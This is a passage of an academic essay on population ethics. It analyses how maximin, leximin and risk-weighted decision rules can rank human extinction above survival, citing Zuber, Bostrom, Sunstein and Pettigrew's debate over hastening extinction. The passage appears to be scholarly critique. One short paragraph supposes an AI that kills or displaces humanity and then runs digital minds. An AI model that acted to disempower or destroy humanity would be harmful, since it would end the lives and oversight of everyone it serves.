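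The preference for E over A is closely related to this. One person at +1 outranks A. If we remove that person, we lose one mildly good life and arrive at E. To avoid preferring E to A, we would have to value that life so highly that losing it outweighs the whole difference between +1 and −100. A better method for comparing populations of different sizes might therefore seem to remove both results.

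Leximin can take everyone into account, not only the worst-off. *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber 2014) defines a version for populations of different sizes, which Arrhenius had suggested. This *rank-by-rank leximin* lines up both populations from the worst-off person upwards and compares the people at each rank, as far as the smaller population reaches. If they match at every rank, it compares the remaining members of the larger population with the critical level. It still ranks a population of one person at +11 above G, because that person is better off than the worst-off person in G. The other 999 people in G would count only if the lone person were at exactly +10, and G would then be better.

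*Leximin population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) derives a different version, mainly from two axioms. *Hammond Equity* allows a gain for a worse-off person to outweigh any loss for a better-off person who stays ahead. The other axiom makes the ranking independent of the welfare of people who are already dead. As Asheim and Zuber describe the resulting procedure, we add imaginary people at the critical level to the smaller population until both populations are the same size, then apply ordinary leximin. If the critical level is zero, we add 999 imaginary people at 0 to the person at +11. The worst-off member of this padded population is at 0, so G is better.

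*Padded leximin* thus avoids the odd result about G, but it produces another. To compare G with 1,001 people at +0.1, the rule adds one imaginary person at 0 to G. The larger population then ranks higher because its worst-off person is at +0.1 rather than 0. It would still rank higher if everyone in G were at +10,000. The rule can therefore rank a population with lives barely worth living above one with excellent lives when it has just one more person, whereas the original repugnant conclusion requires a great many more.

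Zuber proposed *population-adjusted maximin* to avoid both problems. Let $n$ be the size of a population and $m$ the welfare of its worst-off member. The value of the population is

$$V(n,m) = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m \le 0, \\ \kappa_n\, m & \text{if } m > 0. \end{cases}$$

The weight $\kappa_n$ equals 1 for a single person and never falls as the population grows. If it stays at 1 for every size, the rule is plain maximin. If it equals $n$, G has a value of 10,000, and a lone person would need a welfare above 10,000 to outrank it. Zuber proves that his rule avoids the repugnant conclusion exactly when the weight has an upper bound. Without one, a large enough population can make up for any positive minimum, however low. For example, if the first person adds 1 to the weight, the next ½, the next ¼, and so on, the weight never exceeds 2. G then has a value of almost 20, and a lone person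 would need a welfare of about +20 to match it.

The weight applies only to positive welfare because Zuber assumes that for every population there is some non-negative welfare level at which adding a person makes no difference. If a population's worst-off member is at −100, adding someone at that level leaves the minimum at −100, and the larger population must be as good as the smaller one. Repeating the step shows that size cannot matter when the minimum is below zero. So H, with its thousand terrible lives, is no worse than a world containing just one of them. Adding someone at −50 to A would not make A worse either. Zuber regards this as a defect and constructs a leximin version in which adding a life not worth living always makes a population worse.

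The table compares all these rules, assuming a critical level of zero for padded leximin and an upper bound of 2 on the weight. The last column also assumes that a world with one neutral life is as good as a world with nobody in it.

| Rule | One person at +11, or G | 1,001 people at +0.1, or G | One person at −99, or A | E, or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximin | one person | G | one person | E |
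| Rank-by-rank leximin | one person | G | one person | E |
| Padded leximin | G | 1,001 people | one person | E |
| Population-adjusted maximin | G | G | one person | E |

The refinements change only the ranking of good worlds. If someone in A has a life not worth living, each rule still ranks A below a world containing a single miserable person who is slightly less miserable than the sufferer in A.

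### Extending the formal rules to E

The last column goes beyond what these economists proved. Zuber considers only populations of at least one person, and Asheim and Zuber consider only lists of at least one welfare level, so their theorems don't entail anything about E. But the procedures are easy to extend to E, and the extensions agree.

Padding works even when a world has nobody in it. To compare E with a world of 1,000 people, we fill E with 1,000 imaginary people at zero and apply leximin. E then ranks below G and above B, A and H. Rank-by-rank leximin has no ranks to compare when one population is empty, so it compares everyone in the other population with the critical level, and gives the same answers. The tie-break changes the ranking of a world with 999 people at +50 and one at exactly 0, which plain maximin ranks equal to E and both versions of leximin rank above E. A still ranks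 below E under all of these rules because its sufferer is at −100.

Two of Zuber's axioms give a similar result if we apply them to E. Under the first, every population has a non-negative critical level. If E has one too, E's value is at least zero but not plus infinity, which is enough to put E above A. The second requires the ranking to stay the same if we multiply everyone's welfare by the same positive number. This leaves E unchanged because E has nobody in it. So if one person at $c$ is as good as E, one person at $2c$ must be as good as E too. The two one-person worlds must then be equally good, which is possible only if $c$ is zero. An advocate of a positive critical level can resist this last step by arguing that $c$ is itself a level of welfare and should be multiplied too.

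Zuber also applies maximin to choosing how many people there will be, using a simple economic model. A present generation of fixed size owns a stock of a natural resource. It decides how many successors to have and how much of the resource to leave them, and whatever it leaves becomes more productive. A person who consumes 1 unit has a neutral life. For any number of successors, the lowest consumption is highest if everyone in both generations consumes the same amount.

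Suppose each member of the present generation could consume 10 units if they used up all the resources, and that resources left to the next generation become twice as productive. With one successor for each present person, everyone in both generations can have about 6.7 units, far above the neutral level. But 6.7 is less than 10, so plain maximin favours having no successors. Zuber proves that this holds in this model for any amount of the resource and any rate of productivity growth, because each additional person reduces what everyone can have.

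Giving weight to population size can reverse this. If $\kappa_n$ is the square root of $n$, and welfare depends on consumption as Zuber assumes in his numerical examples, having successors becomes better once the present generation could consume more than about 2.6 units each. Plain maximin, which lacks this weight, can favour the end of humanity even when every life would be worth living. But the world it selects in this model still contains the last generation, whose minimum welfare the rule raises, so that world is not E.

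## Why extinction may not leave an empty world

Real extinction would differ from E, the empty world. The people who died in it would still have lived, as would everyone before them, and animals or digital minds might live on afterwards. If any of these individuals count, a history that ends in extinction has a worst-off individual, and plain maximin can rank it by how bad that individual's life is, without the conventions that E required.

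### People who die in the extinction

Humanity could die out without anyone dying early if people stopped having children, but most other routes to extinction kill everyone alive. Individual maximin counts those deaths only through their effect on lifetime welfare. Suppose a woman whose lifetime welfare would have been +50 dies painlessly at forty with +25. Her loss changes the ranking only if +25 is the lowest welfare in the world. Eight billion people could lose as much as she does without affecting the minimum, as long as one other person is worse off than all of them. The rule therefore captures little of the concern that extinction is bad mainly because it kills so many people.

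The deaths do matter if they leave someone very badly off. A slow extinction by famine could do that, and so could a painless one, because death fixes a person's lifetime welfare at the level it has reached. Suppose illness has left a ten-year-old girl at −30 so far, but she would recover and finish at +40. If everyone dies painlessly tonight, she stays at −30. Suppose also that she would be the worst-off of those who died, and that the worst-off person now alive would finish at −20 if humanity continued. Extinction can then rank higher only if someone born later would fall below −30. An agonising extinction that leaves someone at −120 ranks below even a future whose worst-off person is at −100.

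An early death can also raise lifetime welfare. Someone whose lifetime welfare is −50 so far, with only pain ahead, might finish at −80. If that would be the lowest lifetime welfare in the world, extinction now raises the minimum. But the minimum would rise just as much if that person alone died painlessly, so this is no reason for anyone else to die.

In *The Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) lists the "Early Death" objection that ranking by average welfare favours immediately ending every existing life below the average. Individual maximin avoids the parallel objection as long as it keeps counting people after they die. Killing the worst-off person then does not remove them from the population, and it makes the worst life worse if they had good years ahead.

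### People who have already lived

Most writers on population ethics also count people who died long ago. *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber, 2018) describes this as the standard approach. On this approach, individual maximin ranks whole histories, from the first life to the last.

Suppose the worst life so far was at −60, and that extinction would be painless and leave nobody lower. A history that ends now scores −60. A history that continues with a worst future life of −40 also scores −60, because it contains the same past, so the two tie. They still tie if everyone from now on has a life at +1,000. If the future contains a life at −100, the continuing history scores −100 and ranks below extinction. No future can raise the score above −60, so a continuing history can at best tie with extinction.

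That ceiling is probably very low. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) estimate that around 100 billion humans have ever lived. For animals, they deliberately use cautious figures. Assuming that 100 billion wild mammals were alive at any time and a tenth died each year, they calculate that at least 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals have lived in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Many of these lives were short and may have been close to neutral overall, but the worst of so many was presumably dreadful. Painless extinction would rank above a future only if that future contained a life worse than any before it.

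Under uncertainty, counting past lives strengthens the case for extinction, though it may sound reassuring to people who want humanity to survive. When extinction had a value of 0, a gamble on G or A beat it under the expected minimum as long as the chance of A was below one in eleven. With a past life at −60, extinction and G both score −60, and A scores −100. Continuing with a 1% chance of A scores −60.4, so extinction is better, and it remains better however small that chance is. A good future can no longer make up for the risk of a terrible one, because the past life caps its score at −60.

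Leximin's tie-break doesn't reliably help. Suppose humanity dies out through childlessness, so that existing people's lives are the same either way. Under rank-by-rank leximin, the histories with and without extinction match until the comparison reaches the worst future life. At that rank, the history with extinction has the next past life instead, which is better. Extinction therefore ranks above any future with at least one person worse off than the best-off person so far. If the best life so far was +90, extinction would rank above a future with a trillion people at +1,000 and one at +89.

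Tarsney and Thomas prove something similar about another rule, from Asheim and Zuber, which gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight given to the person ranked just below them in welfare. If there are enough background lives, adding one excellent life that is slightly worse than the best of them can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives compensates, which Tarsney and Thomas say "seems crazy".

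Padded leximin avoids this problem because its imaginary people make the two histories equal in size, so the past lives cancel out. If the imaginary people are set at level 0, a future with a life at −40 ranks below extinction however bad the past was, and a future in which everyone is above 0 ranks above it. The drawback, as described earlier, is that padded leximin ranks 1,001 people at +0.1 above 1,000 with excellent lives.

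### Whether the past should matter

Suppose again that the worst known past life was at −60 and the future will contain one at −100, so painless extinction ranks higher. Archaeologists then discover that someone in ancient Egypt had a life at −110. Extinction and survival now tie, because the worst life is at −110 either way. The discovery changes nothing about the future or the people now alive, so it is hard to believe that it bears on whether humanity should continue.

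Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace this "Egyptology" objection to Jeff McMahan, who raised it against average utilitarianism in 1981, and to Parfit, who introduced the Egyptian example. They argue distance in time is only one source of the problem. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child had no more reason than we do to consider the welfare of Egyptians across an ocean she could not cross. The same goes for aliens too far away to contact. Tarsney and colleagues find it less odd for a choice to depend on the welfare of people who trade with each other or share a political community. The worst life in history may belong to someone with no such connection to us.

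A defender of individual maximin can start with impartiality. A person who suffered terribly four thousand years ago mattered as much as anyone alive today, and a ranking of whole histories should not leave her out because she is dead. Tarsney and Thomas similarly argue that it is easy to see why improving the world is a reason to act, but much harder to see why improving only its future should be a reason if the world as a whole gets worse.

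The defender might also appeal to an argument by the philosopher Jane English, described in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations*. Rawls had placed a single generation behind the veil of ignorance and assumed that its members cared about their descendants. In 1977, English proposed putting people from different generations there instead, so that nobody knew when they would live. Any of them might turn out to be the unluckiest Egyptian, so they would want the principles to protect that position. This is a good reason to include the Egyptian when choosing principles for every generation, but a weaker reason to let her life decide between two futures when neither can help her.

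(Perhaps one of them can. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, has the impression that most people think nothing can harm or benefit us once we are dead and gone. If they are wrong, extinction might lower the lifetime welfare of someone who endured a wretched life for her descendants' sake, and a flourishing future might raise it. Past lives would then not set a fixed ceiling.)

Asheim and Zuber favour the alternative, which is to count only people who are alive now or will live later. The archaeologists become irrelevant, and good futures can again rank above extinction instead of tying with it. With the sick girl as the worst-off victim, painless extinction scores −30. It therefore ranks below a future in which nobody falls below −20 and above one with a life at −40.

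But the ranking can now change just because someone dies. Suppose one man alive today will finish at −60 whatever happens, everyone else alive will finish at −30 or above, and the worst later life, if humanity survives, would finish at −40. While he lives, extinction and survival tie at −60. Once he dies, he no longer counts, and painless extinction ranks higher because its worst life is at −30 or above, compared with −40 under survival. Asheim and Zuber accept that for rankings like theirs, consistency over time requires counting the dead.

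Such shifts can set people with the same values against each other. In a case from Tarsney and Thomas, two people choose in turn, each ranking outcomes by the average welfare of those in their own future. The first can create someone with welfare 0 who will be gone before the second person chooses, or someone at −1 who will live later. The second will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. The first chooser creates the person at −1, because counting that person in the average leads the second chooser to create three people at 5 rather than one at 6. Both choosers would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome.

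### Animals, later life and digital minds

A disaster that killed every human might spare other animals. If animals count, the worst life could be one of theirs. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that the average welfare of wild animals is probably close to zero, because most are small and die young, and they find it plausible that the average is negative, at least if welfare consists of pleasure and pain. But individual maximin depends only on the worst life, and animals could have equally bad lives with or without us. The comparison then depends on whether humanity would make the worst animal life better, perhaps by learning to relieve suffering in the wild, or worse, perhaps by farming.

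Surviving animals also make it less useful to exclude past lives from the ranking. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least a trillion wild mammals will live during the next century, and that most human choices will hardly change how many of them live at each level of welfare. The worst of those lives could put a ceiling on a future's lowest welfare level, just as the worst past life did.

Other species might eventually evolve minds as complex as ours, and some of their members might suffer more than any human has. There may also be life elsewhere. The universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if life arises in many places, we would expect about 99% of it to be out of reach. For someone who counts everyone everywhere, a terrible life in a distant galaxy affects the ranking of futures in the same way as one in ancient Egypt.

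An AI that had killed or displaced humanity might also keep copies of human minds, or create new digital minds for its own purposes. Whether these minds would have welfare is an open question. If they did, a single one at −150 would be enough to rank that extinction below A. Even if an asteroid and an AI each killed every human painlessly, the resulting worlds could therefore have very different minimums. There could also be an enormous number of digital minds. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a spacefaring civilisation could support 10<sup>52</sup> lives of a hundred subjective years each. Bostrom's estimate concerns a civilisation descended from ours, but an AI could use the same resources after our extinction.

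### An exchange about the difference principle

In the comments on the forum post about English, one participant argued that Rawls's difference principle would endorse extinction unless at least one of three conditions held:

- We can guarantee in some other way that no future life will be worse than nonexistence.
- The process of extinction brings about worse lives than any that would follow if humanity survived.
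- Humanity's survival prevents worse lives in other populations, such as animals, life that re-emerges, or aliens.

Another participant doubted that the principle applies so widely. On a broad reading, it would forbid any act that helped cause an impermissible inequality, including having a child who turned out to be badly off. Almost everything we do might then be impermissible, which the participant called a "Rawlsian Paralysis Argument". The participant preferred a narrower reading, in which the principle applies to laws and institutions rather than to every act.

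The narrower reading is right about Rawls, who limited his principles to the basic structure of society. *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* notes that he never wrote about existential risk, but argues that the parties in the original position would care greatly about reducing it because it threatens both present and future generations. The first participant's argument works better as a claim about individual maximin, where it is nearly correct. It overlooks past people, whose lives can make extinction tie with survival instead of ranking above it. It also relies on the neutral level, which plays no role in plain maximin. If the worst-off person alive were at +10, painless extinction would outrank a future whose worst life was at +5, even though nobody in that future would have a life worse than nonexistence.

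When asked to explain, the participant said that extinction would leave fewer people near the lowest levels of welfare. That reason is irrelevant under individual maximin, because the number of people near the bottom doesn't affect its ranking.

### When extinction ranks higher

Let $p$ be the worst life that the choice cannot affect, whether in the past or in a distant galaxy. Among individuals alive now, let the worst life be $d$ if humanity goes extinct and $e$ if it continues. Among those who come later, let the worst life be $s$ after extinction and $f$ if humanity continues. Plain maximin ranks extinction higher exactly when

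$$\min(p,d,s) > \min(p,e,f).$$

Since $p$ is on both sides, this holds only if $e$ or $f$ is below all of $p$, $d$ and $s$. If a group is empty, we leave its letter out. The table gives the scores for the examples above, with $p$ at −60.

| Outcome | Worst life among those alive now | Worst later life | Score with the past | Score without the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction, nobody afterwards | −30 | none | −60 | −30 |
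| Agonising extinction, nobody afterwards | −120 | none | −120 | −120 |
| Painless extinction, AI keeps digital minds | −30 | −150 | −150 | −150 |
| Survival, good future | −20 | +10 | −60 | −20 |
| Survival, some bad lives | −20 | −40 | −60 | −40 |
| Survival, extreme suffering | −20 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

Extinction outranks a future whose worst life is at −100 only if everyone who dies in the extinction, and every being that comes afterwards, has a life above −100. If past lives count, they must all be above −100 too. The critical level matters only if we leave out past lives and everyone now alive, and no other beings remain or come later. The world after extinction is then the empty world E, which ranks above the future with extreme suffering if the critical level is above −100.

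## What catastrophe maximin says about extinction

Catastrophe maximin gives the empty world E a total of zero, so it ranks the five worlds A, G, E, B, H from best to worst.

A's total of 49,850 puts it far above extinction, whereas individual maximin with a critical level of zero ranked it below. The two rules agree about the other three worlds. A total can't be negative unless somebody's welfare is, so whenever catastrophe maximin ranks E above an inhabited world, individual maximin does too. As long as we know what will happen, then, catastrophe maximin favours extinction less often. (Someone who subtracts a positive critical level from each person's welfare before adding will favour it more often. At a critical level of +20, G's total falls to −10,000 and E ranks above it, though A stays ahead at 29,850.)

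Catastrophe maximin also makes past lives irrelevant to the ranking, though they could cap every future's score under individual maximin. Past lives add the same amount to every total, so we can count only welfare from tonight onwards. Painless extinction that leaves nobody behind then scores zero, and the deaths matter because of the good years people lose. Extinction scores below zero if it is agonising or if it leaves behind animals or digital minds whose total welfare is negative.

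### Certain extinction against a gamble

The comparison changes when we don't know which world an option will produce. The table scores five options under catastrophe maximin and under the expected minimum, the version of individual maximin that averages over states. E counts as zero in both columns.

| Option | Catastrophe maximin | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| E for certain | 0 | 0 |
| A for certain | 49,850 | −100 |
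| 95% chance of G, 5% chance of H | −100,000 | 4.5 |
| 99% chance of A, 1% chance of E | 0 | −99 |
| 99% chance of E, 1% chance of H | −100,000 | −1 |

Catastrophe maximin favours certain extinction over the gamble on G or H, even if the chance of H is one in a trillion (assuming that we may not ignore possibilities that small). The expected minimum favours the gamble. So individual maximin and catastrophe maximin can each favour extinction where the other does not. Individual maximin can do so because of one terrible life in an otherwise wonderful world, and catastrophe maximin because of a possible future that is bad in total, even if it is very unlikely.

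The fourth option ties with certain extinction. This is hard to accept, because the fourth option almost guarantees A and at worst leads to the same empty world. A tie-break that compares the second-worst states would rank it above certain extinction.

The last option, an attempt at extinction that might fail and lead to H, scores no better than the gamble on G or H. Catastrophe maximin therefore favours extinction only when extinction rules out every future with a negative total, and it is doubtful that anyone has such an option. Any real attempt to end humanity could leave survivors in a ruined world. If every option could lead to H, and H would be equally bad in each case, all the options score the same and the rule gives no reason to prefer extinction.

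### When extinction is the worst state

Suppose someone values E at −1,000,000 instead of zero, because extinction would end everything humanity might have achieved. Even H for certain is then better than extinction. Catastrophe maximin now ranks any option with no risk of extinction above any option with some risk of it, however small, as long as no other state is as bad.

Catastrophe maximin is no longer strict about extinction if every option carries some risk of it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, points out that a physical catastrophe starting in a distant galaxy could destroy us at any moment, whatever precautions we take. If extinction is the worst state under every option, maximin selects the act that would bring the greatest benefits if extinction were coming, which Bostrom says implies that we should all start partying "as if there were no tomorrow".

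Suppose a society can spend money either on defences that cut its risk of extinction from 10% to 1%, or on enjoying itself. If humanity survives, the total is 10,000 either way. If it doesn't, the total before the end is 90 with the defences and 100 without them. Maximin ranks enjoyment higher because its worst total is 100 rather than 90. The expected total is about 9,901 with the defences and 9,010 without.

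Bostrom (2013) reaches this result in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* without giving extinction a negative value. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, which makes an early end worse than a long future. He mentions in a note that some theories allow for states much worse than nonexistence, but sets those states aside. If we include them and cannot rule them out, his reasoning applies to them instead. Maximin then favours whatever would make H slightly less bad, and both the partying and the risk of extinction become irrelevant.

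Bostrom recommends a different rule of thumb, *maxipok*, which maximises the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is premature extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, so reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. Maximin would give that reduction no value, because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is.

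Maxipok counts neither extinction nor a permanent H as an OK outcome, so it doesn't help choose between them. It also has critics among people who care about the long-run future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other interventions rival reducing existential risk in expected value.

### Maximin as a rule for regulators

Choosing extinction to avoid H has the form of an extreme precaution, because it gives up every good future in order to rule out a terrible one. Whether that could ever be sensible depends partly on when maximin is a sensible rule at all. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, thinks that it is generally a bad rule for regulation, likely to reduce well-being, but finds it attractive under any of four conditions:

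- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that removing them may be worthwhile even in expected value.
- Regulators cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes they can imagine. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight.
- The probability distribution has a "fat tail", so that very bad outcomes are more probable than usual.

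Under the first two conditions, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend removing the worst case, and maximin adds little. Maximin contributes most under Knightian uncertainty, because the usual form of cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, argues that such uncertainty exists, against economists who think that people's choices always reveal probabilities. We could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't show that the dogs know the odds.

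Sunstein's main worry is what we lose by taking precautions. If we could remove a possible catastrophe while giving up almost nothing, we obviously should, and we would hardly need a rule to decide. In practice, removing one danger can create others or forfeit large gains. Strict regulation of genetically modified food, for example, could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. A society that spent money to remove every potential catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for serious hazards with a 90% chance of occurring, and could end up in poverty or worse. New technology may also bring what he calls "miracles", extraordinarily large benefits of low or unknown probability, and a rule based only on worst cases leaves them out.

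Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much we lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, with no probabilities available. Under maximin, we would ban it. Sunstein suggests that we might reject the ban if a loss of $10 million is not very serious. This is a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, though it still requires us to judge how much better or worse the outcomes are.

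Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10% or 60%. He also says that eliminating AI's worst cases would forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But he ultimately supports strong protective measures against genuine catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and AI is one of his examples. He accepts that this may lead to too many precautions, and he thinks no simple rule can replace judgement in the hardest cases.

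Extinction does badly on Sunstein's second question. It avoids H but gives up A and G, and with them everything good. It fails one of Rawls's conditions for the same reason, since few people would find an empty world a satisfactory minimum and care little about doing better. Defenders of catastrophe maximin who apply the rule only when these conditions hold can therefore usually reject extinction, even when H is possible.

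### Moderate risk aversion

A much weaker aversion to bad outcomes can still favour extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) directs this argument at *longtermism*, the view that our most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future and to improve the lives in it. Longtermists usually argue that such work has the highest expected value. Pettigrew accepts their measure of value, which he takes to be total human pleasure minus pain, and changes only how they handle risk.

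He uses *risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Unlike an ordinary expected value, it weights each outcome partly by where that outcome ranks among the others. Let $P(\ge u_i)$ be the probability of getting at least $u_i$ and $P(> u_i)$ the probability of getting more. The value of an option is

$$\sum_i \left[R(P(\ge u_i)) - R(P(> u_i))\right]u_i,$$

where the function $R$ represents the chooser's attitude to risk. It rises continuously from $R(0)=0$ to $R(1)=1$. Pettigrew mostly uses $R(x)=x^k$. If $k$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary expected value, and a higher $k$ moves weight from good outcomes to bad ones. As $k$ grows without limit, all the weight goes to the worst outcome, as it does under maximin.

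Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher named Sheila, who can visit one reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each species gives her the same pleasure. The second reserve has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems quite reasonable, and she would prefer it at any $k$ above about 1.03. At $k=1.5$, which he calls moderate risk aversion, the even chance of 100 is worth about as much to her as seeing 35 species for certain.

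In his model, a donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities: the Happy Future Fund, which reduces the risk of extinction, or the Quiet End Foundation, which works to end humanity painlessly. The unit of value is one year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: ten billion people at a time for a billion years | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 |
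| Middling: long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10<sup>11</sup> | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable: as long and populous as the happy future | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and a donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers it by the same amount. The other three probabilities each change by one part in 99,000 in the opposite direction. Donating to the Happy Future Fund raises ordinary expected value by about a billion units, and donating to the Quiet End Foundation lowers it by about as much.

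The happy future is the best outcome, so its weight is $R(10^{-5})$, or $10^{-5k}$. The miserable future is the worst, so its weight is $1-(1-10^{-7})^k$, which is very close to $k\times 10^{-7}$.

| $k$ | Weight of the happy future | Weight of the miserable future | Better donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> | Happy Future Fund |
| 1.5 | 3.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | Quiet End Foundation |
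| 2 | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | Quiet End Foundation |

At $k=1.5$, the miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. The Happy Future Fund makes both futures more probable, so it lowers the risk-weighted value by about nine million units. The Quiet End Foundation raises it by about the same amount. Pettigrew states the result for $k$ above 1.5, but on his figures the ranking already reverses at about 1.41.

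Catastrophe maximin instead ranks the three options equally. Each scores −10<sup>19</sup> because the miserable future is possible under all three. A moderately cautious donor has a reason to hasten extinction that an infinitely cautious donor lacks, because only the moderately cautious donor's rule responds to small changes in probability.

Pettigrew finds that the result holds for $k$ of at least 1.5, whatever the initial probability of extinction. Art and knowledge might add value to the happy future beyond the pleasure they give. At $k=1.5$, they would have to multiply that future's value by more than about 2.5 to change the result, and at $k=1.6$ even a factor of 8 is not enough. The result is less secure if both charities also spend money on improving any surviving future. The Happy Future Fund then quickly comes out ahead at $k=1.5$, though not at $k=2$ over the range he tests.

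If the probability of the miserable future were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, the middling future would count for more than the miserable one, and the Happy Future Fund would be better at any moderate $k$. Nobody has good evidence for either probability.

Pettigrew then extends the argument to donors who are not risk-averse themselves. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. All eight value the summit and fear injury equally, but three are too risk-averse to want to continue. He thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that when we impose a risk of harm on others, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious. Most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a risk-neutral donor might have to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

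Pettigrew does not advise anyone to act on this conclusion. Many readers will take it as a reason to reject the longtermist's theory of value or the consequentialism behind it. Pettigrew says he doesn't know what we should conclude, and hopes only that people will think harder about risk in moral decisions.

### The reply in *The Monist*

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh replied to Pettigrew's paper in the same 2024 issue of *The Monist*. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, they first ask why we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk. If such an attitude is only someone's personal judgement about how to pursue their goals, it doesn't tell us what is good for them, and we have little reason to adopt it unless we are their legal proxy or elected representative.

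If it does tell us what is good for them, there is another problem. Suppose two policies give Ann and Bob a small benefit, a large benefit or nothing, depending on which of three states holds.

| | 1% | 1% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann | small | small | small |
| First policy: Bob | large | nothing | nothing |
| Second policy: Ann | large | nothing | small |
| Second policy: Bob | small | small | nothing |

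Buchak's theory allows Ann to prefer the first policy because it guarantees her a small benefit. It also allows Bob, with the same attitude to risk, to prefer the first policy because a 1% chance of a large benefit seems better to him than a 2% chance of a small one. So the first policy would be better for both. But in every state, the two policies produce the same pair of benefits and differ only in who gets which, so an impartial policymaker should apparently be indifferent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that preferences about risk probably don't track people's interests, although they accept that one could reject the impartiality principle instead.

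They also explain the climbing case differently. On their account, the leader should turn back because going on would expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explanation allows a doctor to perform a risky but promising procedure on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the procedure, because the patient may well be risk-averse. The appeal to consent fits these cases better, but it doesn't obviously help longtermists, since future people can't consent to the risks we impose on them either.

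Kowalczyk and Venkatesh then discuss the *non-identity problem*, which Parfit made famous. Many of our choices affect who will exist, and therefore what attitudes to risk future people will have. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child in her thirties who is certain to have a satisfactory life. The first child would grow up risk-averse and the second risk-seeking. Whichever child she has, she should have made the other choice, because the first child's attitude favours waiting and the second's favours the gamble.

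Evaluating each option by the attitude to risk of the person it would create can favour creating someone who would be worse off in every case. Suppose two possible children face the same even gamble, and the risk-averse child's life would be slightly better however the gamble turned out. The risk-seeking child values the gamble more, so this method can favour creating that child.

Pettigrew partly anticipates the difficulty by proposing that if we would refuse a risk on behalf of each population that might exist, we should also refuse it when we don't know which one will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be risk-averse, and note that the puzzles return if the populations are risk-averse to different degrees.

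These objections don't apply to Pettigrew's first argument, because it concerns donors who are risk-averse themselves. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object to that argument on the grounds that extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. For any given reduction in the probability of that future, it is better to make happy or middling futures more likely than to make extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. Working against permanent totalitarianism, for example, might do this. Since people will not all voluntarily stop having children, realistic ways of hastening extinction would probably involve violence or disaster and could leave survivors in a worse world. An advanced AI that threatened extinction might also disempower humanity without killing everyone.

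Pettigrew's own figures make this objection very strong. A donation to his Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. At $k=1.5$, a side effect that raised that probability by one in a trillion would make the donation worse than doing nothing.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that risk aversion can weaken one reason for delaying extinction, that humanity might later prevent suffering elsewhere. Suppose civilisations on Earth and one other planet have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and otherwise both become dystopias, worth −100 each. If humanity goes extinct now, only the other planet's future is at stake, and at $k=2$ that gamble is worth −2, which is worse than an empty planet, worth 0. If humanity waits, it has an even chance of becoming able to prevent civilisation on the other planet, and it then goes extinct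 either way. Waiting is worth −15.5, even though it could remove a gamble that the theory counts as bad, because the new middle outcome, with both planets empty, takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia. Someone who only wanted to prevent as much suffering as possible would wait.

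## The world destruction objection and the replies to it

*Negative utilitarianism* is the view that we should minimise total suffering and give happiness much less weight, or none. Critics have long objected that a negative utilitarian who could end all life painlessly would have a duty to do so. Individual maximin faces the same objection because, with a critical level of zero, it ranks the empty world E above world A, even though 999 of the thousand people in A flourish.

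### From Popper's notes to Smart's ruler

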